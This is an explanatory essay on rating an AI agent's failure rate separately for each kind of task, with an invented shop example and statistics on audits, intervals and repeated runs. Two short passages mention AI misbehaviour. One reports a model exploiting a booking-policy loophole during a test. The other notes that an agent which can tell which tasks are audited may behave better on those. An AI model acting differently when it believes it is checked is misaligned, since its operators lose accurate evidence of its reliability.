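# Rating an AI agent's reliability separately for each kind of task

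## What it means to trust an agent for one kind of task

An AI agent is an AI model together with the instructions, tools and software through which it acts. A chatbot returns text for a person to read, whereas an agent can send an email, change a database or issue a refund itself. Anyone who delegates work to an agent has to judge how far to rely on it. They can give it a single overall rating, like a seller's star score in an online shop, or rate it separately for each kind of work, so that the same agent can count as dependable for data entry and doubtful for refunds. The choice matters most after a mistake, when someone has to decide whether an error with a refund is also a reason to worry about the agent's emails.

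### The agent, its operator and its record

The operator is the person or organisation that assigns tasks to the agent and is responsible for the results. The agent includes more than the model. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the agent under test as the model together with its harness, the software that passes the model its inputs, runs its tool calls and returns its results.

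The harness can greatly affect how well a model performs. ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes tests of machine reasoning, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model through unfamiliar turn-based games with two different harnesses. The first let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The second preserved the model's internal reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the first harness and 98.6% with the second at the highest effort setting. At the low setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. Results from one harness are therefore weak evidence of how the same model will perform in another, and a rating should apply to the model and harness together.

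A task class is a set of tasks that share one reliability rating. The operator decides how broad each class is, so "refunds" can be a class, and so can "refunds under £50". The failure rate of a class is the share of its tasks that the agent gets wrong, by a criterion fixed beforehand. Such a criterion can count a good result as a failure. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.5 model failed a flight-booking test as written because it had found a loophole in the booking policy that gave the user a better result. But if the operator decides afterwards what counts as a failure, the rate will partly measure the operator's leniency.

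Auditing a task means checking its outcome, whether or not anyone suspected a failure. The outcome is the state of the world when the agent has finished. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may report that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The agent's track record is the log of its tasks and their checked outcomes, organized by class and date. A global rating reduces this record to one reliability figure for everything the agent does.

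Reliability is a property of the agent, while trust is a person's attitude towards it. Here, reliability means a low failure rate on a given kind of task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, to cover consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure and limits on harm. A bare failure rate misses most of this, and it counts a formatting slip and a deleted file as one failure each. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. It distinguishes trust from reliance, which is behaviour. An operator may trust a system and still not use it, for example because there is no time to switch it on.

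Philosophers distinguish three-place trust ("A trusts B to do X") from two-place trust ("A trusts B"). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of trusting a neighbour to water a plant but not to look after one's daughter. An agent's rating for handling refunds expresses three-place trust, while a global rating is an attempt to express two-place trust.

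Most philosophers who have written on the question take the three-place form (A trusts B to do X) as basic and think that general trust grows out of it over time. Faulkner objects that an infant trusts its mother without any task in mind. Domenicucci and Holton compare trust to love and friendship, which hardly anyone would analyse as being for a particular service. Both objections draw on close personal bonds. An operator who hands refunds to software has no such bond to start from, so the majority view seems the better guide here, and confidence in the agent as a whole has to come from its results on particular kinds of work. The operator also doesn't need the sort of trust that can be betrayed. A reliability rating can rest on what Faulkner calls predictive trust, which is reliance plus a belief that the other party will deliver.

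### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See wrote about autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers, which people had relied on too much in some cases and too little in others. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Researchers call the first error misuse and the second disuse. Both depend in part on how well a person's trust matches what the system can do, and Lee and See describe this match with three measures.

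The first is calibration, or how closely trust matches the system's actual capability. An operator who expects 3 failures in 100 emails, and over time sees about 3, has well-calibrated trust in the agent's email. Expecting only 1 failure is overtrust. Lee and See would call expecting 10 distrust, because the operator's trust falls short of what the system can do.

Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability. Suppose an agent's true failure rates run from 2% in its best class of task to 20% in its worst, while the operator expects rates from 5% to 7%. The operator has a separate estimate for each class and may even rank them correctly, but the highest estimate is only 1.4 times the lowest, while the highest true rate is ten times the lowest.

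The third measure, specificity, concerns what the trust attaches to. Functional specificity is the degree to which trust distinguishes between a system's functions and modes. When it is low, trust reflects the capabilities of the entire system. Temporal specificity is the same idea applied to time and circumstances. When it is high, trust follows changes in capability as they happen, and when it is low, trust reflects only long-term changes. If a software update in May doubles an agent's failures with refunds, an operator who looks only at a two-year average will hardly notice for weeks. (There is a limit to how closely trust should follow events, since a rating that jumps with every result will mostly be following chance.)

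This scheme fits AI agents well but not perfectly. An autopilot's designers list its modes, so a pilot knows that each mode is a separate thing to trust. An agent that takes instructions in ordinary language has no such list, so the operator has to define the task classes, and functional specificity is only as good as those classes.

People seem able to trust an agent separately for each kind of task. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) found that 20 students who used one agent for five everyday tasks trusted it more for some than for others.

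### What one overall figure hides

The running example and its numbers are invented. A small online shop uses one agent for five kinds of work and audits 520 of the agent's tasks.

| Task class | Audited tasks | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer email | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| Data entry | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| Code fixes | 120 | 12 | 10% |
| Refunds | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| Contract summaries | 10 | 1 | 10% |
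| All work | 520 | 30 | 5.8% |

An operator who remembers only the bottom row, a failure rate of 5.8%, expects 30 failures in the 520 tasks, and the audits found 30. This trust is perfectly calibrated over all the work together, but only because errors on different kinds of task cancel out in the total. It has no functional specificity. The operator would expect 11 or 12 failures in 200 emails, but there were 6, and two or three in 40 refunds, but there were 8. The operator therefore distrusts the agent on emails and overtrusts it on refunds. The shop may waste hours rereading emails that are mostly fine while refunds go out with too little checking.

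Another agent could earn the same rating while failing on roughly one task in seventeen in every class, with no pattern. Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. If the failures are mostly in refunds, the shop can leave refunds to its human staff and lose little, but no such division of labour would help with random failures.

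The other trouble with the average is that it depends on the mix of work. The overall failure rate is a weighted sum:

overall rate = (share of work in class 1 × failure rate in class 1) + (share in class 2 × failure rate in class 2) + … and so on through the classes.

In the shop's record, email has a weight of 200/520, or 38%, and refunds have a weight of 40/520, or 8%. If the agent's work becomes half email and half refunds after a bad holiday season, its overall failure rate becomes 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 20% = 11.5%, even though it is as reliable at each kind of task as before. The shop should then expect 115 failures in 1,000 tasks, rather than the 58 it would expect from the old global rating.

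The average can also make the agent seem to improve when it hasn't. If its work is half email and half data entry, the overall rate falls to 2.5%, again with no change in the agent. Even if the agent got worse at both, with rates of 4% for email and 3% for data entry, the overall rate would be 3.5%, and an operator who watched only that figure would think the agent had improved from 5.8%.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show the same effect in benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks on which developers compare agents. In their example, an agent succeeds with probability 0.2 on one task, which comes up 75% of the time, and with probability 0.8 on another, which comes up 25% of the time. The average is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, which is not the agent's success rate on either task. If the two shares are swapped,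 the average becomes 0.65.

More testing does not necessarily fix this. Milletarì and Kundu split the variance of an average over M tasks into two parts, (τ² + s²)/M, where τ² is the spread in success probability between tasks and s² is the noise between runs of the same task. Running each task many times shrinks s² but does not change τ². Only adding tasks can reduce the τ² contribution, and even this assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the work the agent will face. If the mix is unrepresentative, they note, further attempts cannot correct it. Another thousand audits in the old proportions would give the shop a more precise estimate of the 5.8%, but that figure would still be the wrong forecast for a month of refunds.

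If the mix of work is steady and the shop only wants to know how many mistakes to expect, the global rating of 5.8% is still the right number, and it is based on 520 audits. The 10% for contract summaries is based on one failure in ten tasks and could easily be far off. An operator who uses the separate rating therefore gives up some precision for relevance, which is usually worthwhile when the decision concerns a particular task. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) similarly recommends that software developers ask "how good is this agent on tasks like this one" and look up its results on problems of comparable difficulty instead of its overall score.

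### Two extreme rules, and the question between them

Separate ratings don't settle what to do about a new failure. Suppose the shop's agent gets a 41st refund wrong by paying back a customer whose order was too old to qualify.

One extreme rule is to update only the rating for the class of task that failed. After a failed refund, the refund failure rate rises from 20% (8 in 40) to 22% (9 in 41), and the other four ratings don't change. This rule uses only direct evidence, leaving the email rating alone since the failure didn't involve email. But it assumes that the classes have nothing in common. The same model handles all five, often with the same general instructions and some of the same tools, and a fault in any of these could appear first in refunds simply because refunds are hard.

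The opposite rule is to update every class equally. If the estimated failure rate for refunds rises by two percentage points, email goes from 3% to 5% and data entry from 2% to 4%. This rule accounts for the fact that the agent is one system, but it lets one failed refund outweigh a lot of evidence about other work, including 194 emails that passed their audits. Over time, each refund failure would also raise the rates for every other class, and the separate ratings would no longer reflect how the agent performs in each class.

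Lee and See's account of trust helps explain why both rules are appealing. Trust can be based on performance, meaning what a system has done and how well, which depends on the task and the situation. It can also be based on process, meaning how the system works. Lee and See say that a person then trusts the agent itself rather than its specific actions. An operator who treats the bad refund purely as performance will correct only the refund rating, while one who takes it as a sign of how the agent works will want to correct every rating. Neither can tell which reading is right just from knowing that the refund was wrong.

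Whether a mistake in handling a refund should lower trust in an agent's other work depends on what caused it. If the refund instructions still give a 60-day limit, although the shop moved to 30 days last year, the agent did what it was told, and its emails and code fixes are no more suspect than before. If the agent instead confuses day and month in dates such as 03/04, it could also put wrong dates into data entry, contract summaries and any email that mentions a deadline, though most code fixes would be unaffected. The operator therefore needs to find out what caused the failure and which other kinds of task the same cause could affect.

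A failure is local if its cause affects a single task class, like the outdated refund limit, and systemic if its cause affects many or all classes, like the misread dates. Each of the two extreme rules is right at one end of this scale, since a cause confined to refunds should change only the refund rating and a cause that affects every class to the same degree should change them all. Many causes will fall in between, and even the date problem doesn't justify lowering all five ratings by the same amount.

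Whether a failure is local or systemic depends on how far its cause reaches, not on how much damage it does. A local failure in the payment system can be very expensive, while a misplaced comma in everything the agent writes is systemic but harmless. The label also depends on how the operator has divided tasks into classes. If the shop split refunds into full and partial refunds, the outdated limit would affect two classes instead of one, although the fault and its remedy would be the same.

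## Dividing the work into task classes and recording the results

An operator has to define the task classes before rating them, and any one task fits several possible classes. Suppose a customer writes to the shop in French to ask for a refund. The agent has failed 8 of its 40 audited refunds (20%) and 7 of its 50 audited tasks in French (14%), which were 40 emails and 10 refunds. Across all 520 audited tasks, its failure rate is 5.8%. The estimated chance that it will fail on the new request is therefore 20%, 14% or 5.8%, depending on whether the operator groups the request with refunds, tasks in French or all tasks.

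Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) adapts a definition from *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007). The problem arises when a single case belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and an event is more frequent in one class than in the other. In one of Roth and Tolbert's examples, 99% of the crowd at a rodeo got in without paying, but only 10% of the boy scouts and 33% of the Canadians did. Alfred is a Canadian and a former boy scout, and nobody has data on others like him. Those percentages alone can't determine how likely he is to have paid.

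One old answer, which Roth and Tolbert trace to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the most specific class that has reliable data. For the shop, that might be refunds in French, where the agent has failed in 4 out of 10 cases. But ten cases are very few, and the operator could keep narrowing the class, first to French refunds over £100 and then to those on gift orders, until it contains only the current request. Roth and Tolbert make the same point about an insurer who wants to know whether a customer called Alice will die within a year. If everyone in the comparison group must be identical to Alice, the group is empty. If the group can include people who differ from her, the insurer can choose them in many ways, and each gives a different death rate.

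Narrow classes therefore have too few cases. If the shop divided its five kinds of work by two languages and three price bands, it would have 30 classes, averaging 17 audited tasks and one failure each. Broad classes have plenty of cases but can hide weak spots. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, correctly answered 75.1% of a mathematics benchmark's questions on combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those on geometry with trigonometry. A single rating for mathematics would misstate the model's reliability on both kinds of question.

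### Starting, splitting and merging

There is no single correct way to divide the work, but an operator can start with a sensible division and revise it as results come in. A good initial class contains tasks that need the same skills and tools, can be checked in the same way, and do about the same amount of harm when they go wrong. Tasks that need the same skills and tools tend to fail for the same reasons. The way of checking matters because it affects how many failures the operator finds. The operator can run a code fix to test it, but someone has to compare a contract summary with the contract and may miss errors. Harm matters because the operator will use the rating to decide how closely to check the work, and £500 refunds may need closer checking than £5 refunds even if the agent gets both wrong equally often.

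The operator should split a class when the agent's failures are concentrated in tasks that share some feature. The feature has to be visible before the agent starts, or the operator can't use it to sort incoming work. Of the shop's 40 refunds, 28 were full refunds and 12 were partial refunds, where the customer returned only some of the items. The agent failed 2 of the full refunds (7%) and 6 of the partial ones (50%).

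Luck could produce such a pattern, and the operator can calculate how likely that is. If the 8 failures were distributed at random among the 40 refunds, there would be about 76.9 million possible arrangements. In about 372,000 of these, at least 6 of the failures would be among the 12 partial refunds. That is a chance of 0.5%, which makes partial refunds a strong lead. The chance of 4 or more failures among the 10 refunds in French is about 9%, so French is a weak lead.

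Even so, the 0.5% makes the case for a split look stronger than it is, because the operator went looking for a pattern. They may also have tried the payment method, the day of the week and the size of the order. If they tried 20 unrelated features, each with a 0.5% chance of showing so strong a pattern by luck, the chance of finding at least one such pattern is about 9%. The 50% failure rate is probably too high as well, because the operator singled out partial refunds for having gone badly, and some of that was likely bad luck that won't recur.

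A split chosen after seeing the failures therefore needs to be confirmed on new cases. Over the next month, the shop audits 30 partial refunds and 30 full refunds, drawn at random, and finds 10 failures among the partial refunds and 2 among the full ones. If both kinds were equally likely to fail, 10 or more of the 12 failures would be partial refunds only about 1% of the time, and this time the operator was testing only one feature. The shop can now split the class. It should use the 33% failure rate from the new cases for partial refunds and drop the 50% that prompted the search.

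An operator can merge classes whose failure rates it can't tell apart. If card refunds and bank-transfer refunds fail at 18% and 21% over a few hundred cases each, the shop gains little by rating them separately, and a combined rating would have twice the data behind it. With few cases, though, almost any two rates are hard to tell apart, as the next section explains. Code fixes and contract summaries both fail at 10% in the shop's record, but they should stay separate whatever their rates, because they need different skills and different checks, and a new fault could easily affect one and not the other.

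### Methods that find classes from data

An operator can't read thousands of logged tasks to find patterns, but researchers have automated much of the search. Slice discovery means looking for subsets of the data, or slices, on which a model does unusually badly. Zeng and colleagues describe two such methods. TextDiff gives a language model a sample of failed tasks and a sample of successful ones, prompts it for possible explanations of the difference, and then measures performance on the tasks that fit each explanation. QualEval uses a language model to draw up a fixed number of capabilities, such as 20, and assigns each task to some of them. Because both methods produce a flat list, their classes can be too broad to locate a fault or too narrow to be generally useful.

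Zeng and colleagues' method, EvalTree, arranges tasks in a hierarchy of groups. A language model first writes a short description of the capability that each task tests. A second model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar lists. A clustering program then divides the tasks into groups and keeps dividing them until each group holds a single task. Finally, the language model summarizes each group, working from the smallest up to the largest.

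The search for weaknesses starts at the top of this tree. At each group, the program tests whether the model's accuracy is below a user-set threshold by more than chance would usually explain. It reports the group as a weakness only if every subgroup with enough tasks also falls below the threshold. If a model does badly at algebra overall but well at the four basic operations, the program continues down the tree, since the problem may be with abstract algebra.

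Zeng and colleagues tested EvalTree on made-up results for an imaginary model with ten known weaknesses. It recovered them more accurately than TextDiff or QualEval for most list lengths. They also built trees from one part of a benchmark and checked how real models did on the rest, where accuracy in the weak groups was generally below the threshold, as it should be. This second check matters because EvalTree tests many groups and doesn't correct for the number of tests. An operator using it would have the same problem as the shop with its 20 features, but on a much larger scale, and would also need fresh cases. The method also needs a lot of data, and 40 refunds would be enough for only one or two splits.

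Another approach is to classify tasks by what they demand, without looking at the agent's failures. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences and the volume of work in a task. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above". A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and the result is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels".

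They then measured 15 language models on the same scales. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If its abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the task exceeds the model's ability on the second scale, so the researchers would predict a failure and could identify its cause. Because the scales are defined before the results are known, nobody can have chosen them to fit the failures.

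Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict from the demand ratings whether a model would answer a question correctly. They scored it by how often it gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. Its average score across the 15 models was 0.84 on kinds of task it had seen, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Predicting from a model's overall accuracy alone scores 0.5, because every question gets the same probability of success.

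These results are encouraging for rating an agent on work it hasn't done yet, but they come from tests of models from early 2025 or earlier, on text questions that seldom required a model to act. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on agent-like tasks is limited. A shop could still use the idea on a small scale by scoring each refund request by the number of items, policy rules and currencies involved.

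The French refund belongs to two overlapping classes, and the methods so far don't settle which one to use. Multicalibration, a technique from research on algorithmic fairness, avoids the choice. It gives each task its own predicted failure rate and requires the average prediction within every class on a list to match the share of tasks in that class that failed. The classes can overlap as much as the operator likes.

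The shop's ratings of 3% for email and 20% for refunds don't pass this test. For the 40 emails and 10 refunds in French, they predict 40 × 3% + 10 × 20% = 3.2 failures, but there were 7. The table shows two sets of predictions that do pass. Set A assumes that French adds the same number of percentage points to the email and refund failure rates. Set B uses the record in each row.

| Task | Audited | Failed | Set A | Set B |
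|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email in English | 160 | 3 | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| Email in French | 40 | 3 | 10.7% | 7.5% |
| Refund in English | 30 | 4 | 17.6% | 13.3% |
| Refund in French | 10 | 4 | 27.2% | 40.0% |

Both sets give the right totals for email, refunds and French, yet they differ by 13 points on refunds in French. Roth and Tolbert argue that such a disagreement is useful because it identifies a group of tasks on which at least one set must be wrong. The shop can audit more French refunds and correct whichever set does worse. Repeating this removes any large disagreement that affects a large share of the work. It doesn't give the true probability for a single request, and it takes time when the disputed group is as small as this one. Until more French refunds come in, the estimate is somewhere between 27% and 40%, and the shop should probably check the request by hand.

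### What each log entry needs

Since the classes will change, the log needs enough detail for the operator to sort old tasks into new classes. A shop that had recorded only "refund, failed" could not have found the problem with partial refunds.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Class and features | Refund; partial, in French, £120 | Lets the operator redraw the classes later |
| Difficulty | 2 out of 3, set before the agent starts | Allows fair comparison between agents that do different work |
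| Agent version | Model, instructions, software and date of last change | Keeps the results of an old version apart from those of a new one |
| Tools | Payment system, order database | Shows when failures in several classes involve the same tool |
| Outcome | £80 refunded, £60 due: fail | Supplies the failure rate |
| Type of failure | Wrong amount | Helps to trace the cause |
| Severity | Low: money recoverable | Keeps a typing error from counting as much as a lost payment |
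| Checker | Name, and whether the check was random | Exposes grading errors and biased samples |

An operator can classify failures by type and severity by adapting the scheme that Rabanser and colleagues gave to a language model that judged agents' work. The types include faulty reasoning, timeouts, failed calls to other software, exposure of personal data and irreversible changes to data. Severity runs from 0 to 10. A wrong output or a recoverable mistake scores between 1.5 and 3, and a destructive operation or loss of data scores at least 8.5. The judge also has to consider context, so deleting a test table scores lower than deleting a real one.

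Raters should judge a task's difficulty before the agent starts. If they wait until afterward, they may be tempted to call a task hard because the agent failed it.

### Why audits must be random

People tend to check the work that looks wrong, which catches mistakes but doesn't show how common they are. Say the agent sends 1,000 emails and gets 30 of them wrong, a failure rate of 3%. The staff check only the 60 emails that looked odd or drew a complaint, and they find 18 failures. If the operator divides 18 by the 60 emails checked, the failure rate appears to be 30%, ten times the true rate. Dividing by all 1,000 emails gives 1.8%, which is too low because it misses the 12 failures among the 940 unchecked emails. A random sample of 200 emails would contain about 6 failures, and the operator could use the sample's failure rate as an estimate for all 1,000, allowing for sampling error.

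The bias also differs between classes. A customer will complain about a refund that is £20 short but may well keep quiet about one that is £20 too high. A wrong postcode in the stock records may bother nobody for months. Ratings based on complaints would therefore make the agent look more reliable at data entry than it is, and the comparison between classes would mostly reflect who notices mistakes.

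An agent's confidence ratings are a poor substitute for random checks. Rabanser and colleagues asked 15 models to rate their confidence after each task in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. For most models, choosing tasks by confidence separated successes from failures no better than choosing at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

The shop should keep checking and correcting suspicious tasks, but it should mark those checks in the log and leave them out of the failure rate. It doesn't have to audit every class at the same rate. It can check half of the refunds and one in twenty emails, as long as it picks the tasks at random within each class and the agent can't tell which ones they are. An agent that can tell may behave better on those tasks, as a later section discusses.

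When an operator checks some kinds of task at a higher rate than others, it has to weight the results by each kind's share of the work. In the audit of 30 partial and 30 full refunds, the shop deliberately oversampled partial refunds. It found failures in 10 of the partial refunds (33.3%) and 2 of the full ones (6.7%). If 70% of refunds are full and 30% are partial, as in the original record, the failure rate for all refunds is 0.7 × 6.7% + 0.3 × 33.3% = 14.7%. The unweighted rate, 12 of 60, would be 20%.

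### Harder work can make a better agent look worse

Random audits fairly represent the work an agent did, but different agents don't always do the same work. Suppose the shop tries two agents on refunds and gives Agent A most of the partial refunds.

| Refunds | Agent A: failures | Agent B: failures |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Partial | 24 of 80 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
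| All | 25 of 100 (25%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

Agent A fails less often than Agent B on both full and partial refunds, but more often overall. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It arises because 80% of Agent A's refunds were of the harder kind, compared with 20% of Agent B's. To compare them fairly, the operator can apply each agent's two failure rates to the same mix of refunds. With 70% full refunds and 30% partial ones, Agent A would fail 12.5% of the time and Agent B 19%.

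This mistake is more likely when the work is managed well. An operator who notices that Agent A is careful will send it the harder cases, which will make its overall record worse.

Comparing agents at the same level of difficulty works only if the difficulty comes from the task itself. If an agent's muddled first reply turns a simple refund into a long dispute, logging the case as hard would excuse the agent for a problem it caused. This is another reason to set the difficulty rating at the start.

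### When the grading is wrong

A logged failure can also come from an error in the test. τ-bench grades an agent automatically by comparing the final state of a database with the state its designers expected. Cuadron and colleagues reviewed its 50 airline tasks in 2025 and found errors in 24, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore based their main results on the other 26 tasks and compared these results with those from the full set.

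All the models were significantly more accurate on the clean tasks, so some of their apparent failures had been grading errors. Their confidence also matched their results better. On a faulty task, a model that did everything right and reported high confidence could be recorded as both wrong and overconfident.

Bad grading can make an agent look weak in a task class when it isn't. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In a group of tasks about sensitive communication, GPT-4 ranked well below some much weaker models. The group contained many toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. An operator who read only the ranking would have tried to fix a weakness that GPT-4 didn't have.

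Grading errors distort the recorded failure rate most in classes where the agent rarely fails. If the agent gets 3% of its emails wrong, and a checker catches all of these but also rejects 2% of the good emails, the logged failure rate will be 3% + 0.97 × 2% = 4.9%. Nearly two in five of the logged failures would be false alarms. If the agent fails on 20% of refunds, the same checker would add only 1.6 points to that rate.

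A second person should therefore recheck a sample of the results, including both passes and failures, before the operator splits a class or lowers a rating. If the operator has only the failures rechecked, any corrections can only make the agent look better.

### What repeated runs add

The benchmark results above come from a Princeton University study that measured more than accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Besides τ-bench, they used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also made tools fail at random, changed the format of the data, and reworded the requests. They calculated twelve metrics from the results.

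| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, when data formats and tool interfaces change, and when users reword their requests |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a combined score for both |
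| Safety | How often the agent keeps to the rules, and how severe its violations are |

Their overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1% would still have a good average.

Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the two years, but reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The researchers suggest this is because τ-bench gives an agent a limited set of actions, while GAIA's open-ended questions leave more ways to go wrong, though they don't rule out other explanations. Rewording a request, for example, did little harm to most leading models on τ-bench but caused marked drops for several models on GAIA. This gives operators a reason not to assume that a new model's improvement in one class of work will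 carry over to another.

The newest models broke far fewer rules in τ-bench than the older ones, but the most common violation in all of them is directly relevant to the shop: getting a charge or a refund wrong. The study is limited to two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and it relied on a language model to judge safety violations. The researchers also chose to give the three parts of the overall score equal weight.

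The five runs per task make it possible to tell an agent that fails predictably from one that fails at random, even when both succeed 60% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference with a score for outcome consistency:

consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²,

where p is the agent's success rate on one task over its repeated runs. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60 tasks in 100 and always fails the rest has a p of 1 or 0 on every task and scores 1. An agent with a 60% chance on every task has a true p of 0.6 and would score (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04 over a very large number of runs. (With only five runs, chance makes some tasks look more consistent than they are, and its expected score is about 0.23.)

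The difference is large. If every attempt at a task has a 60% chance of success, the agent will succeed at least once in five attempts on 99% of tasks, but all five times on only 8%. In the Princeton study, outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers think that larger models may have more ways to approach a task and so vary more from run to run.

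Repeated runs help the shop decide whether a class is worth splitting. The operator can rerun the 40 audited refunds on a copy of the payment system, where no money moves. If the same 8 refunds fail every time, they probably have something in common, and the operator should look for it. If the agent gets most of those 8 right on a second attempt, and some of the 32 earlier successes now fail, the failures are spread across all refunds and no new class will isolate them. The shop would then do better to check every refund, or to run each one twice before paying and send it to a person if the results differ.

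## Estimating the failure rate of each class from few cases

The failure rates in the shop's record are raw rates, meaning failures divided by audited tasks. The raw rate is a decent estimate for the 200 emails but close to useless for the ten contract summaries, where one different result would have moved it from 10% to 0% or 20%.

### The range of rates that fit the record

The operator can show how uncertain a raw failure rate is by putting an interval around it. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval contains the failure rates that are reasonably compatible with the record. If an agent fails one of ten tasks, the interval runs from 0.3% to 44.5%. At a true rate of 44.5%, ten tasks would produce at most one failure only 2.5% of the time, and at 0.3% they would produce at least one failure only 2.5% of the time. Intervals built this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

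| Task class | Failures | Raw rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer email | 6 of 200 | 3% | 1.1% to 6.4% |
| Data entry | 3 of 150 | 2% | 0.4% to 5.7% |
| Code fixes | 12 of 120 | 10% | 5.3% to 16.8% |
| Refunds | 8 of 40 | 20% | 9.1% to 35.6% |
| Contract summaries | 1 of 10 | 10% | 0.3% to 44.5% |

Code fixes and contract summaries have the same raw failure rate, but the shop knows the true rate for code fixes far more precisely. It can be fairly sure that the agent gets at most about one code fix in six wrong, while the agent could be failing on anywhere from almost none to nearly half of the contracts. The shop can also be confident that refunds go wrong more often than emails, since their intervals don't overlap.

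Many evaluations use a simpler formula, the raw rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the contract summaries, this gives a range from −8.6% to 28.6%, even though a failure rate can't be negative. If all ten summaries had been good, the interval would have had zero width, wrongly implying that the agent never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on 80,000 simulated sets of results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

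The exact interval tends to be wider than necessary, and two recommended alternatives are slightly narrower. For the contracts, the Wilson interval is 1.8% to 40.4%, and a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely is 2.3% to 41.3%. The choice among the three matters little here, since ten cases are too few for a precise estimate with any of them. The exact interval is the cautious choice, which suits an operator deciding what to let an agent do.

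All these formulas treat each result as an independent coin flip. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) warns that this understates the uncertainty when results are related, as they are when an agent attempts the same task several times. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, ran four language models on the GAIA benchmark, with ten attempts at each task. On most tasks, a model passed every time or failed every time. (Rabanser and colleagues found more variation between runs, so an operator should measure this for its own agent.)

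Suppose the shop runs the agent ten times on each of its ten contracts. It will have 100 results, but if the agent always passes or always fails on a given contract, they are worth no more than ten. A standard formula covers the cases in between:

effective number of cases = number of results ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.5, the 100 results are worth about 18. The same problem arises when the shop audits 20 refunds from one afternoon, all affected by the same faulty price list.

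### What a run of successes can show

An agent with a perfect record in some class still has a failure rate, and the operator can calculate how high it might be. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that the agent gets n independent tasks right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the shop needs a run so long that an agent with a 5% failure rate would achieve it no more than 5% of the time:

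0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4.

The agent therefore needs 59 straight successes. To show a failure rate below 1%, it needs 299, because ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1. For a small failure rate p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the number of successes needed is roughly 3/p. After n tasks without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate is roughly 3/n.

Allowing one failure raises the number of tasks the shop needs to 93 to show a failure rate below 5%, and to 473 to show one below 1%. The shop also has to decide in advance where the count begins. If it restarts the count after each failure and waits for 59 successes in a row, it will eventually pass almost any agent.

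These numbers are a serious problem when errors are rare and costly. For example, the agent's summary of a contract might sometimes omit an automatic renewal clause, and each omission might cost the shop £20,000. If this happens in one summary in 200, it costs an average of £100 per summary, far more than a minor error in every tenth summary would. But the shop has seen only ten summaries, none with this fault, which shows only that the rate is below 26%. To show that it is below one in 200, the shop would need 598 summaries without an omission. At two contracts a week, this would take almost six years, and the developer would have replaced the model long before then.

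For such errors, the track record can reveal a dangerous agent but can't realistically show that an agent is safe. The shop has to limit the damage another way, such as by having a person check every contract for renewal clauses.

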